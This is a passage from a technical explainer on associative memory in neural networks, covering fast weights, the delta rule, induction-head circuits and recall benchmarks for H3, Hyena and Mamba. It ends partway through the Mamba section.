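A fast-weight memory becomes more flexible when keys and values are separate vectors. For each token, it adds the outer product of a value **v** and a key **k**, and it reads with a query **q**:

**W**<sub>*t*</sub> = **W**<sub>*t*−1</sub> + **v**<sub>*t*</sub>**k**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>T</sup>

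**W**<sub>*t*</sub>**q** = Σ<sub>*j*≤*t*</sub> **v**<sub>*j*</sub> (**k**<sub>*j*</sub> · **q**)

The second line follows by the same regrouping as before. An attention layer without its softmax would compute the same thing, as Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. With the softmax, each value gets a weight proportional to exp(**k**<sub>*j*</sub> · **q**). No matrix of fixed size can reproduce this exactly for every query, so the layer has to keep all the keys and values.

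In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential with a product φ(**k**) · φ(**q**), where the simple function φ makes every entry positive. The layer can then add **v**φ(**k**)<sup>T</sup> to a matrix **W** and discard the token. They called the result a linear transformer because its computation grows linearly with the length of the text. Schlag and colleagues showed that, apart from a step that rescales the output, it is the same system as the outer-product networks of the early 1990s. The trained matrices that produce keys, values and queries act as the slow network, and **W** is the fast one. Irie and Gershman note in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) that Ba and colleagues had already used the same derivation in 2016, for the special case where the hidden state is both key and value.

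### Interference and the delta rule

A matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited number of pairs. Suppose c has the key (1, 0), k has the key (0, 1), and each digit's value is a ten-entry vector with a 1 in that digit's place and zeros elsewhere. After the memory has stored c9 and k8, the query c returns only 9, at strength 1, and the query k returns only 8, because the dot product of the two keys is zero.

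Now the pair j3 is stored, and j has the key (0.6, 0.8). The scalar product of this key with the key of c is 0.6, and with the key of k it is 0.8. With simple addition, c therefore also returns 3 at strength 0.6, and k also returns it at 0.8. The query j returns 3 at full strength, but also 8 at 0.8 and 9 at 0.6. Only keys at right angles to each other avoid this interference, so keys with *d* entries allow at most *d* pairs without it, which is two pairs in this example.

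Ba and colleagues knew that error-correcting rules make better use of a weight matrix, but preferred simple addition. Schlag and colleagues used such a rule, the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had introduced in 1960. It first reads what the memory already returns for the new key, then stores only the difference:

**W**<sub>*t*</sub> = **W**<sub>*t*−1</sub> + β<sub>*t*</sub>(**v**<sub>*t*</sub> − **W**<sub>*t*−1</sub>**k**<sub>*t*</sub>)**k**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>T</sup>

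The network chooses the write strength β<sub>*t*</sub>, between 0 and 1, for each token. In the example, reading j before storing it returns 9 at 0.6 and 8 at 0.8. With β = 1, the rule subtracts these and adds 3, and the three queries then return:

| Query | Simple addition | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| c | 9 at 1; 3 at 0.6 | 9 at 0.64; 3 at 0.6; 8 at −0.48 |
| k | 8 at 1; 3 at 0.8 | 3 at 0.8; 8 at 0.36; 9 at −0.48 |
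| j | 3 at 1; 8 at 0.8; 9 at 0.6 | 3 at 1 |

The delta rule recalls the new pair perfectly, but it recalls the old pairs less accurately than addition does. Its strongest answer to k is now 3, which is wrong, whereas addition still ranks the right digit first for all three queries. The delta rule cannot add capacity for a third pair, and when the memory is too full, it favours the newest pair.

The delta rule has an advantage over addition when a key gets a new value. If only c9 and k8 are in memory and c5 arrives, addition leaves 9 and 5 tied at strength 1. The delta rule removes the 9, writes the 5 and leaves k8 untouched. A decay rate such as λ also weakens the old 9, but it weakens k8 just as much. In another case, from Irie and Gershman, the same pair arrives twice. Addition doubles the stored value, while the delta rule leaves it unchanged.

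### How many pairs a fast-weight memory can hold

Schlag and colleagues measured the limit with a synthetic retrieval test. The network read a list of random key-value pairs, each with a different key, and then had to return the value for one of the keys. They trained a separate model for each list length, from 20 to 600 pairs in steps of 20.

With keys of 64 numbers, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, just below the theoretical limit of 64. The researchers then used a φ that makes each key longer. Its simplest form turns two numbers into four, and the signs of the original two determine which one of the four is above zero. Keys with different combinations of signs therefore end up at right angles. Versions with keys of 128, 256 and 384 numbers began to fail as the number of pairs approached those lengths. Another method, which uses random projections to approximate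 the softmax, never reached zero error. Softmax attention did best, although it had trouble learning more than 500 pairs.

The close match with theory makes this good evidence about storage, but the test is easier than letter-digit recall because each key and its value arrive as a single input. The network doesn't have to work out that a digit belongs to the letter before it, so the experiment doesn't test the part of induction that links a token to its predecessor. The score is also a squared error, which penalizes any contamination even if the right value is still the strongest.

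In a second test, each sequence had 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys and 20 values, with repeats, and the right answer was the latest value for the key. The models had enough room for all 20 keys, but simple addition still failed because it can't remove old values from memory. The delta rule did better than all the alternatives that Schlag and colleagues tried.

The delta rule also helped with predicting ordinary text. On 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, a small linear transformer had a perplexity of 38.3 with addition and 35.5 with the delta rule, compared with 34.1 for a standard transformer. When a somewhat larger model kept its memory from one stretch of text to the next, perplexity was 29.4 with the delta rule and above 260 with addition. Longer keys, which had helped so much in the synthetic test, did not improve the models that used addition. Schlag and colleagues suggest that predicting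 text may not require exact retrieval. If so, the number of pairs a model can hold in a synthetic test may be a poor guide to how well it predicts text.

### The fast-weight family today

Irie and Gershman define fast-weight networks as recurrent networks whose state is a matrix, and they show that many recent designs differ mainly in how they update it. Leaving out φ, some of the rules are:

| Model | New state of the memory |
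|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | λ**A** + η**hh**<sup>T</sup> |
| Linear transformer, without rescaling | **W** + **vk**<sup>T</sup> |
| RetNet | λ**W** + **vk**<sup>T</sup> |
| Mamba-2 | λ<sub>*t*</sub>**W** + **vk**<sup>T</sup> |
| DeltaNet | **W** + β<sub>*t*</sub>(**v** − **Wk**)**k**<sup>T</sup> |
| Gated DeltaNet | λ<sub>*t*</sub>**W** + β<sub>*t*</sub>(**v** − **Wk**)**k**<sup>T</sup> |

RetNet, from 2023, uses almost the same rule as the 2016 network, but with separate keys and values. In Mamba-2, the 2024 successor to Mamba, the decay rate depends on the current input, so the model can keep its memory at some tokens and clear it at others. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay rate to DeltaNet, the model of Schlag and colleagues.

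All the rules in the table except those with a delta term multiply the old state by a single number and add something new, so they are state-space models with a matrix as their state. With a delta term, the update also depends on what the memory already holds for the current key. According to Irie and Gershman, this allows DeltaNet to solve problems that models with only decay cannot, such as deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones.

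These models now compete with transformers on average across many language tasks, but Irie and Gershman report that transformers are still far better at precise retrieval. They attribute this to the softmax, and argue that without it even a memory that keeps every token would be no more powerful than a fixed matrix. In the example with c, k and j, the three keys have scalar products of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with the query j. If an attention layer multiplies these by 20 before applying the softmax, the correct digit gets 98% of the weight, although the keys are still only two numbers long. However, the layer has to store every key and value, so some recent models combine fast-weight layers with a few layers of standard attention.

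## Two lookup procedures read out of trained networks

Scores on recall tests don't show how a trained network finds its answer, but researchers have looked inside two kinds of network and described the steps. In 2014, Graves and colleagues inferred a procedure for the neural Turing machine from plots of its memory. In 2021, a team at Anthropic worked one out for small transformers from their trained weights. Both networks find a match by content and return what comes one step later, but they make that one-step shift at different points in the procedure.

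### Memory traces of the neural Turing machine

A memory trace shows which vectors the network writes at each time step, which rows it writes to and which rows it reads. In the trace for the copy task, the head focuses sharply on one row at a time and moves forward one row per step. During the output phase, it reads the rows in the order it wrote to them, and the vectors it reads match the ones it wrote. Graves and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a short program: write each vector and move forward one row, jump back to the start at the end marker, then read and move forward again. The jump uses a content-based lookup, and the other moves use shifts.

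The trace for associative recall is harder to interpret. It comes from one test sequence, run on a network with an LSTM controller and a single head. The network received a list of items, then item 2 again, and correctly produced item 3. In the last three steps, the head read the three rows that held the three vectors of item 3. It jumped straight to those rows, which is odd because the query was item 2 and the items are random.

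Graves and colleagues found the explanation in the writes. The network also wrote to memory when it received the delimiter after each item, although the delimiter contains no data, and it wrote a different vector each time. When they analysed the memory further, they found that the key for the lookup corresponded to the vector written at the delimiter after item 2, and that the head then shifted by one row. They inferred this procedure:

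1. Write the three vectors of an item to three successive rows.
2. At the delimiter, write a compressed code for the whole item to the next row.
3. After the query, compute the same kind of code from the query item.
4. Find the row that contains this code.
5. Shift by one row, to where the next item begins, and read that item.

An item has 18 random bits and a row has 20 numbers, so there is room for such a code. With it, the network can identify an item in one comparison instead of matching three vectors separately.

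This reading is plausible, partly because the design leaves few alternatives. A head can only look up a row, stay where it is or shift, so its path through memory shows much of the procedure. But the published evidence comes from one sequence, and Graves and colleagues report no test in which they erased a code or blocked the shift to see whether recall failed. They went a little further with a sorting task, in which each vector has a priority and the network must output the vectors in order of priority. They suspected that the priority determined the row, so they fitted a linear function of priority to the observed rows, and the fit was close.

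The trace also isn't from the version of the network that did best on long lists, which had a feedforward controller and four heads. That version may have learned a different procedure, because a feedforward controller would have to read an item's vectors back before it could compress them.

### The two parts of an attention head

For *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues trained transformers on ordinary text, with at most two layers and nothing in those layers except attention. In such a network, each position in the text has a vector **x**, which starts out as a representation of the token there. Every head reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. For a head at position *i*, the two main steps are:

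score(*i*, *j*) = **x**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup> **W**<sub>*Q*</sub><sup>T</sup> **W**<sub>*K*</sub> **x**<sub>*j*</sub>

output(*i*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> **W**<sub>*O*</sub> **W**<sub>*V*</sub> **x**<sub>*j*</sub>

A softmax turns the scores into the attention weights *A*<sub>*ij*</sub>. The query-key product **W**<sub>*Q*</sub><sup>T</sup>**W**<sub>*K*</sub> determines where the head attends, and the output-value product **W**<sub>*O*</sub>**W**<sub>*V*</sub> determines what it passes on from there. A head can therefore select a token by one property and copy a different property of that token.

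In a network with a single layer, **x**<sub>*j*</sub> contains no information about the neighbours of token *j*. After the final k, the right answer is 8 in the sequence c 9 k 8 k and 9 in the sequence k 9 c 8 k. But the 9 is at position 2 in both, the 8 at position 4 in both, and the query is the same. Each head therefore gives 8 the same attention relative to 9 in the two sequences, although it would need to favour a different digit in each.

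Single-layer models instead learn many rules that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current one together raise the probability of a third. For example, "mind" becomes more likely when the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier. Most heads use such rules for a crude kind of copying, making an earlier token more likely to recur wherever the model learned in training that it is a plausible next word. This doesn't help with random tokens, because no continuation is more plausible than another.

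### The induction circuit

A second layer solves the problem because its heads can use the first layer's output. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, one first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token and copies its identity into the current position. At the 8 in c 9 k 8 k, the vector then encodes both the current token, 8, and the previous token, k. According to *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the head transforms the previous token's representation when copying it, which keeps the two distinct.

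An induction head in the second layer uses the copy as its key. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since an earlier head's output contributes to a later head's keys. (In Q-composition it contributes to the queries, and in V-composition to the values.) The scores of the induction head then include a term of the form

score(*i*, *j*) = **t**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup> **W** **t**<sub>*j*−1</sub>

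where **t** identifies a token and **W** is the product of the trained matrices along the path. If **W** gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to every position whose previous token is the same as the current one. The output-value part copies the token found there and makes it more likely as the next prediction. Where there is no match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

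So the second layer is needed only to get information about the previous token into the key. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a "smeared key" transformer, in which every key is a mixture of a token's own key and the one before it:

**k**<sub>*j*</sub> ← σ(α) **k**<sub>*j*</sub> + (1 − σ(α)) **k**<sub>*j*−1</sub>

Each head has one trainable number α, which the function σ turns into a proportion between 0 and 1. Suppose the query for k has a scalar product of 10 with the key of k and 0 with all others. With ordinary keys, the final k in c 9 k 8 k splits nearly all its attention equally between itself and the earlier k, with almost none going to the 8. If σ(α) is 0.2, the token 8 gets a score of 8, each k gets a score of 2, and the 8 receives over 99% of the attention.

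Ordinary one-layer transformers never formed induction heads. With smeared keys, they went through the abrupt change that deeper models undergo early in training, when induction heads appear and in-context learning improves sharply. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than usual. Because smearing supplies the previous token's key and little else, this is strong evidence that a single layer had lacked access to that key.

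### Evidence for the circuit

Elhage and colleagues tested their account in two other ways. In one, they gave the two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the tokens that would come next.

Elhage and colleagues also examined the weights. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive, and many are complex. The induction heads stood out for having strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching matrix **W** and the copying matrix. The researchers had selected these heads because they read heavily from the first layer, which does not imply positive eigenvalues, so the check isn't circular. But it isn't conclusive, because, as they acknowledge, a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens less likely to be copied.

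A software bug caused an error in one of their diagrams. The corrected version confirms the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the simple circuit does not fully describe even this small model.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, measured how incomplete the simple account is in another two-layer, attention-only transformer. They listed the paths through the network that the account treats as important, then replaced the input with unrelated text on all other paths to the induction heads. If the account were complete, this would leave the model's error unchanged. On their scale, 100% means no change for any example, and 0% means that the account does no better than one in which the induction heads have no effect.

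| Part of the account | Simple version | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Value: the token to copy | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query: the current token | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key: the previous token | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The refined version allows for other first-layer heads that pass on information about the same token, which helps a lot with values and queries. It hardly helps with keys, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took as a sign that tokens further back also affect the match, in agreement with the corrected diagram. The test used ordinary web text and counted everything the heads contributed to predictions, including where nothing was repeated, so the low totals do not mean that the circuit fails at induction. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of head sufficient for induction in the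 small model. They also estimate that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

Other researchers have reproduced the general findings, according to a note that one of the original team added in 2023. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model they examined that had more than one layer, including models with up to 13 billion parameters. In small models they removed heads one at a time, and in-context learning dropped sharply when they removed induction heads. In large models they identified the heads only by behaviour and could not trace the circuit through the feedforward layers that ordinary transformers have between their attention layers.

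The 2014 procedure has had much less scrutiny. Graves and colleagues inferred it from activity in memory and did not analyze the weights or publish an ablation. Collier and Beel matched the network's learning speed in 2018, but a network could learn at the same speed with a different procedure. The evidence for the induction circuit in small transformers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the lookup procedure in the neural Turing machine, even though the 2014 account is simple and fits the memory activity well.

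### The same sequence in both networks

The sequence c 9 k 8, followed by the query k, can illustrate both procedures. In the neural Turing machine, if each symbol stands for an item of three vectors and writing begins at row 1, the first k occupies rows 9 to 11.

| Step | Neural Turing machine | Induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The first k arrives | Writes k to rows 9–11 and its code to row 12 | Puts k at position 3, with a copy of 9 |
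| The 8 arrives | Writes 8 to rows 13–15 and its code to row 16 | Puts 8 at position 4, with a copy of k |
| The second k arrives | Computes the code for k again | Computes a query that matches a copy of k |
| Match by content | Row 12 | Position 4 |
| Offset by one | Shifts from row 12 to row 13 | Already made when the 8 arrived |
| Answer | Reads 8 from rows 13–15 | Copies 8 from position 4 |

When it reads, the neural Turing machine finds the earlier k and then moves to the 8 that follows it. The induction head finds the 8 directly, because the transformer stored the 8 with a label for the k before it. Both match by content, so both work for items that never occurred together in training.

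The two procedures also differ in how much the network had to learn. The neural Turing machine has a built-in shift, whereas in an ordinary transformer one head has to learn to attend one position back and a later head has to learn to use the result. (Smeared keys are closer to the neural Turing machine because the offset is built in.) The neural Turing machine was also trained only on recall. The transformers of Elhage and colleagues developed induction heads while learning to predict ordinary text, which is more surprising because nobody designed that text to require recall.

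A later experiment suggests that the difference in training does not explain the difference in procedure. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer solely on lists of item-label pairs followed by a query item. They could read the learned procedure almost directly from the weights. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it, and in the second, the query matches the item that the first layer retrieved. A transformer trained only on recall therefore also applied the offset at storage.

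In a simplified version of the network, Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers describe everything the weights can learn under certain assumptions, such as starting from zero. Only three of these numbers grew large in training. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the query with that item, and the last outputs the label. When only these three were allowed to change, the network learned the task just as well and slightly faster, so the three steps are enough for recall, at least in a network this simple.

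### Shifting a position in GPT-2

A transformer could also apply the offset at reading time. Olsson and colleagues briefly report evidence of this in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and call the mechanism "pointer arithmetic". In c 9 k 8 k, a head in an earlier layer attends from the final k to the first k and copies its position, 3, into the final k's vector. The induction head shifts this position forward by one to form its query, so it attends to position 4 and copies the 8. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head contributes to the query. The steps follow the same order as in the 2014 neural Turing machine: find the old k, move forward by one, read.

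The trick requires positions in a form that heads can copy. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector, so its heads can copy positions. In some transformers, these position vectors follow regular waves, so a fixed rotation that trained weights can perform turns each one into the next. Anthropic's small models used positions only to compute queries and keys, so no head could copy them. Many newer models use rotary embedding, which also prevents heads from copying positions.

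*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) confirms that some early heads in GPT-2 carry position information, and contrasts this with Google's Gemma-2, where rotary embedding keeps absolute position out of the values. But it analyzes the position of the current token, whereas pointer arithmetic requires the position of an earlier match. Olsson and colleagues gave no measurements for their own report, so their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence for the main circuit.

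Training may not produce pointer arithmetic even where it is possible. The standard transformer of Muşat and colleagues also added positions to its token vectors, yet it learned to apply the offset at storage. The closest known counterpart to the 2014 procedure is therefore probably an alternative that some transformers use, not their usual way of performing induction.

### Counting what came next

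In 2014, Graves and colleagues tested the neural Turing machine on predicting each bit from the five before it, a task they called dynamic n-grams. The machine did slightly better than an LSTM but never quite reached the best possible score.

In the network's memory trace, the same five bits always led the read head to the same row. One step later, after seeing the next bit, the network wrote to that row, and the vectors it added after a one and after a zero were clearly opposed. Graves and colleagues proposed that each row keeps a tally for one context. One of the network's bad predictions fits this account, because the network had apparently mixed up the rows for 01101 and 01111. The writes also became weaker each time a context recurred, and Graves and colleagues thought this might mean that a row stores a proportion rather than two separate counts. A running average would behave this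 way, since after *n* observations the next one moves it by only 1/(*n* + 1) of the difference between the new observation and the current average.

Ten years later, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on a very similar problem. Each sequence came from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the current symbol alone determines the probabilities of the next one. There were usually two or three different symbols. If *j* has followed the current symbol *i* on *c*<sub>*ij*</sub> of *N*<sub>*i*</sub> occasions, the best estimate of its probability is

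(*c*<sub>*ij*</sub> + α) / (*N*<sub>*i*</sub> + *k*α)

where *k* is the number of symbols and α depends on how the researchers drew the probabilities. Edelman and colleagues mainly used α = 1. With *k* = 2 and α = ½, this is exactly the formula from 2014, except that the earlier task counted what followed five bits and not one symbol. After two ones and a zero, it gives a one a probability of 62.5% in the 2014 task and 60% in a two-symbol chain.

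The transformers learned what Edelman and colleagues call statistical induction heads. As in the induction circuit, the first layer attends to the previous symbol. The second layer attends to all the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. If those symbols are two 1s and a 0, and the layer attends to them equally, 1 gets two thirds of the weight. The extra terms in the formula matter less as the sequence grows, and the trained transformers' predictions came close to the best possible.

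The transformers learned in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability, then they predicted from how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence, and then they suddenly began to take the current symbol into account. Relying on overall frequencies seems to have slowed their learning. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that these frequencies were no longer useful, the transformers learned the full solution sooner. However, *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this work assumed an unlimited supply of training data.

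The neural Turing machine and the transformers make similar predictions in different ways. The neural Turing machine updates a table of counts as it reads, so each prediction takes one lookup, while the transformers keep every symbol and effectively recount for each prediction. A table needs less storage when there are few contexts, such as the 32 in the 2014 task, but the network must keep its rows apart, which the neural Turing machine failed to do when it mixed up 01101 and 01111.

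Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, studied a harder version. Their transformers read 10 to 20 strings from an artificial language, generated by a random machine with 4 to 12 states, and had to predict further symbols. In a network with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous symbol, which gave later layers access to the last two. If those two were "nh", for example, the head in layer 5 attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier "nh". This is the induction circuit with a longer match, and the network again applies the offset at storage.

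Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, small networks that try to extract a given quantity from a model's activations. The probes recovered the proportions of what came next more accurately from transformers than from other designs, but not the raw counts. Graves and colleagues had suspected that the neural Turing machine's memory held such statistics too. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that probes and attention plots can mislead, because a model may contain information that doesn't affect its output. They therefore also compared predictions, using a distance that is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. A large transformer's predictions were 0.16 from those of a model given only overall frequencies and the proportions of what had followed the last one or two symbols. They were 0.36 from those of the true language. Two transformers that differed only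 in their random starting weights were 0.11 apart.

They then built the pattern into other networks by adding heads that always attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the latest one, two or three symbols. With heads for one and two symbols, RetNet's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 92.5%, close to an ordinary transformer's 92.6%. The heads also improved predictions of ordinary text. In models with 340 million parameters, adding heads for up to three symbols lowered perplexity from 16.55 to 15.86 for RetNet and from 16.96 to 15.82 for the transformer. The transformer gained more, although it could in principle have learned such heads on its own.

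## Testing H3, Hyena and Mamba on the same tasks

By late 2022, state-space models (SSMs) were among the best networks for audio and time series, but their perplexity on text was often several points higher than that of transformers. Fu and colleagues suggested that SSMs might lack an ability that attention has, or that attention might have benefited from years of tuning and from chips designed to run it. Perplexity could not distinguish between these explanations, because it averages over everything that helps to predict the next word. Small tasks that need only one or two abilities could show which one was missing, and they take little computation.

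Fu and colleagues took associative recall from the fast-weights experiments of Ba and colleagues. They chose it because of an argument they credit to Olsson and colleagues, that tasks of this kind account for most of a transformer's in-context learning. If that is right, a model that fails at recall should also predict text badly. But the argument was originally about attention heads in transformers, and the evidence for it was strong only in small models.

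### Scores of two-layer models

Fu and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on 5,000 sequences of each task and tested them on 500 more. The networks differed in the layer that replaced attention. S4D is an SSM whose matrix **A** is diagonal, so the entries of its state do not mix. Gated state spaces (GSS) is an SSM for text that also multiplies signals together. The table's last column gives the perplexity of larger models, with 12 layers and about 125 million weights, trained on 50 billion tokens of web pages from OpenWebText.

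| Model | "Induction Head" task | Associative recall | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues inferred from the failures of S4D and GSS that SSMs could neither store the token that follows a particular event nor compare tokens from different parts of the sequence.

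S4D and GSS did much better on recall than on the "Induction Head" task, even though recall requires a model to remember several pairs and the "Induction Head" task only one token. Recall's higher chance level explains part of this difference. The recall sequences were also shorter, at 20 tokens instead of 30, and in Fu and colleagues' formal description of the task, each key is drawn at random from a small set. The same pair can therefore occur several times in one sequence, sometimes just before the query, whereas the token after the marker appears only once and the model has to remember it from there. The two tests probably differ as much in how long a model must remember as in what it must compare.

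### How an H3 layer finds the answer

Fu and colleagues designed the H3 layer to supply both abilities. In its simplest form, it computes

output = **Q** ⊙ SSM<sub>diag</sub>(SSM<sub>shift</sub>(**K**) ⊙ **V**)

As in attention, trained matrices turn each token into three signals, **Q**, **K** and **V**. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. In the shift SSM, the matrix **A** moves every entry of the state down one place, so [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b]. The state therefore lists the latest inputs, and the layer can read the previous input from it. The diagonal SSM can hold a value for the rest of the sequence.

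Fu and colleagues also worked out by hand a set of weights with which a single H3 layer solves recall. A simplified version for the key a shows what happens to the string a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a:

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K**: is this token a? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **K** after the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
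| **V**: the digit, if any | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Product of the two | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal SSM: running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Q**: is this token a? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shift moves the 1 from the letter a to the digit after it, so the multiplication lets the 2 through and blocks the other digits. The running total keeps the 2 until the second a lets it through to the output.

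A running total would give the wrong value if the pair (a, 2) occurred twice, because 2 + 2 looks like a stored 4. The actual construction avoids this by encoding each value as a pattern of zeros and ones. If [0, 1] occurs twice, the total is [0, 2], and the position of the zero still identifies the value.

Each of the four keys has its own head, which stores that key's value, and the query reads from the matching head. Like the induction circuit, H3 applies the offset during storage, but it uses the shift SSM instead of a previous-token head and needs only one layer. With more keys than heads, some keys would have to share a head and could interfere with each other, as in other fast-weight memories. The construction proves that an H3 layer can perform recall, but a trained layer may do it differently, so other researchers later ran interventions on trained models.

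### Better recall and better text prediction

Because Fu and colleagues built H3 to pass the two tests, its near-perfect scores mostly show that the design worked. They are weak evidence that earlier SSMs did worse on text because they lacked recall. The perplexities on OpenWebText are better evidence, because that dataset was not designed around H3. H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, while S4D and GSS were 4.3 and 3.4 points behind.

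GSS was worse than S4D on both tasks but better on text, so results on the tasks do not perfectly predict results on text. H3 also differs from S4D in ways other than recall, so some of its gain could have another cause.

Comparing hybrids helps to separate these possibilities. When Fu and colleagues replaced two of H3's 12 layers with attention, perplexity fell to 19.6, a point lower than the transformer's. GSS with two attention layers reached 19.8. H3's advantage over GSS therefore shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 once both had some attention, as would be expected if H3 mainly supplied something that attention also supplies, most likely recall. But the gain from adding attention suggests that H3 still lacked some of attention's useful abilities, despite its scores of 100% and 99.8%.

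Results on question answering are similar. In the reading test ReCoRD, a model must pick the right name from a passage. Without examples in the prompt, a pure H3 model with 125 million weights scored 15.8%, GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size, scored 39.6%, and the H3 hybrid scored 55.0%. Evidently, a model can pass an associative recall test with 20 tokens and still be poor at finding a name in a paragraph.

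### Longer sequences and larger vocabularies

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli and colleagues made recall much harder and used the scores to choose between designs. They trained a separate two-layer model for each combination of sequence length, from about 1,000 to 131,000 tokens, and vocabulary size, from 10 to 40. They added other small tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs, finding the most common letter and adding numbers.

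Their Hyena layer generalises H3. It alternates multiplications with long convolutions, in which each past input gets a weight that depends only on its age:

*z*<sup>*n*+1</sup><sub>*t*</sub> = *x*<sup>*n*</sup><sub>*t*</sub> · (*h*<sup>*n*</sup> ∗ *z*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *z*<sup>1</sup> is the value signal, each *x*<sup>*n*</sup> is another signal computed from the input, and the filter *h*<sup>*n*</sup> lists the weights by age. H3 is the case with two rounds and filters generated by SSMs. Hyena generates its filters with a small neural network that maps each age to a weight, so a filter can cover the whole text without a separate trained number for every position.

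Poli and colleagues chose this method after comparing six kinds of filter in the same two-round layer. With 131,072 tokens and a vocabulary of 30, Hyena's filters scored 97.2%. Another method that generated its filters with a small network came second at 14.3%, and the other four, including H3's SSM filters, scored 0.6% or less. Unlike the second-best method, Hyena makes the weights fade with age and adds a short filter that covers three tokens. The short filter gives each token direct access to the one before it, which is necessary for linking a value to its key.

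Scores below 1% are strange, because random guesses among 30 tokens would be right 3.3% of the time. The failures may therefore have some cause besides limited memory.

Complete models showed a similar gap. At about 131,000 tokens, Hyena's best attention-free rival scored 2.3%, and the transformer did not fit in memory. At 30,000 tokens, the transformer fit but scored 32.4%, while Hyena scored 100%. However, Poli and colleagues used only 2,000 training sequences and acknowledge that transformers can solve the task with enough examples.

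The length of the sequences is also misleading, because a model does not have to carry one pair across all 131,000 tokens. With 30 possible keys and some 65,000 pairs, each pair occurs more than 2,000 times on average. If the keys are spread evenly, the latest copy of the right pair is typically within about 60 tokens of the query. Poli and colleagues note that a model able to look further back effectively sees more data.

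The effect of vocabulary is easier to interpret. For sequences of 2,048 tokens, they compared recall with the loss of larger models after 5 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text:

| Measure | Hyena | Transformer | H3 | AFT-conv | Ordinary convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on text | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.69 | 3.57 | 4.21 |
| Recall, vocabulary of 10 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 55% | 32% |
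| Recall, vocabulary of 20 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 21% | 11% |
| Recall, vocabulary of 30 | 98% | 92% | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Recall, vocabulary of 40 | 85% | 82% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

H3 had scored 99.8% on the easier test, with 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 10. On this harder test, it scored 92% with the same vocabulary and only 10% with a vocabulary of 40, hardly better than an ordinary convolution. The easier test had shown almost none of the difference between H3 and attention.

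Yet H3's loss on text was close to the transformer's, with perplexities of about 14.7 and 13.3, while the ordinary convolution's perplexity was about 67. The five models rank in nearly the same order on recall and on text, but the size of a gap in recall is a poor predictor of the size of the gap on text. Perhaps the hardest recall test requires more than most text does, or perhaps averaging the loss over all tokens hides failures on the few that need recall.

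### Selection in Mamba

Gu and Dao argued that H3 and Hyena had kept the main weakness of earlier SSMs. Both multiply signals together, but the parts that carry information forward in time still treat every token alike. In Mamba, the current token helps to decide what enters the state, what stays there and what the layer reads out. The simplest case, with a state of a single number, is

*g<sub>t</sub>* = σ(Linear(*x<sub>t</sub>*))

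*h<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *g<sub>t</sub>*) *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *g<sub>t</sub>* *x<sub>t</sub>*

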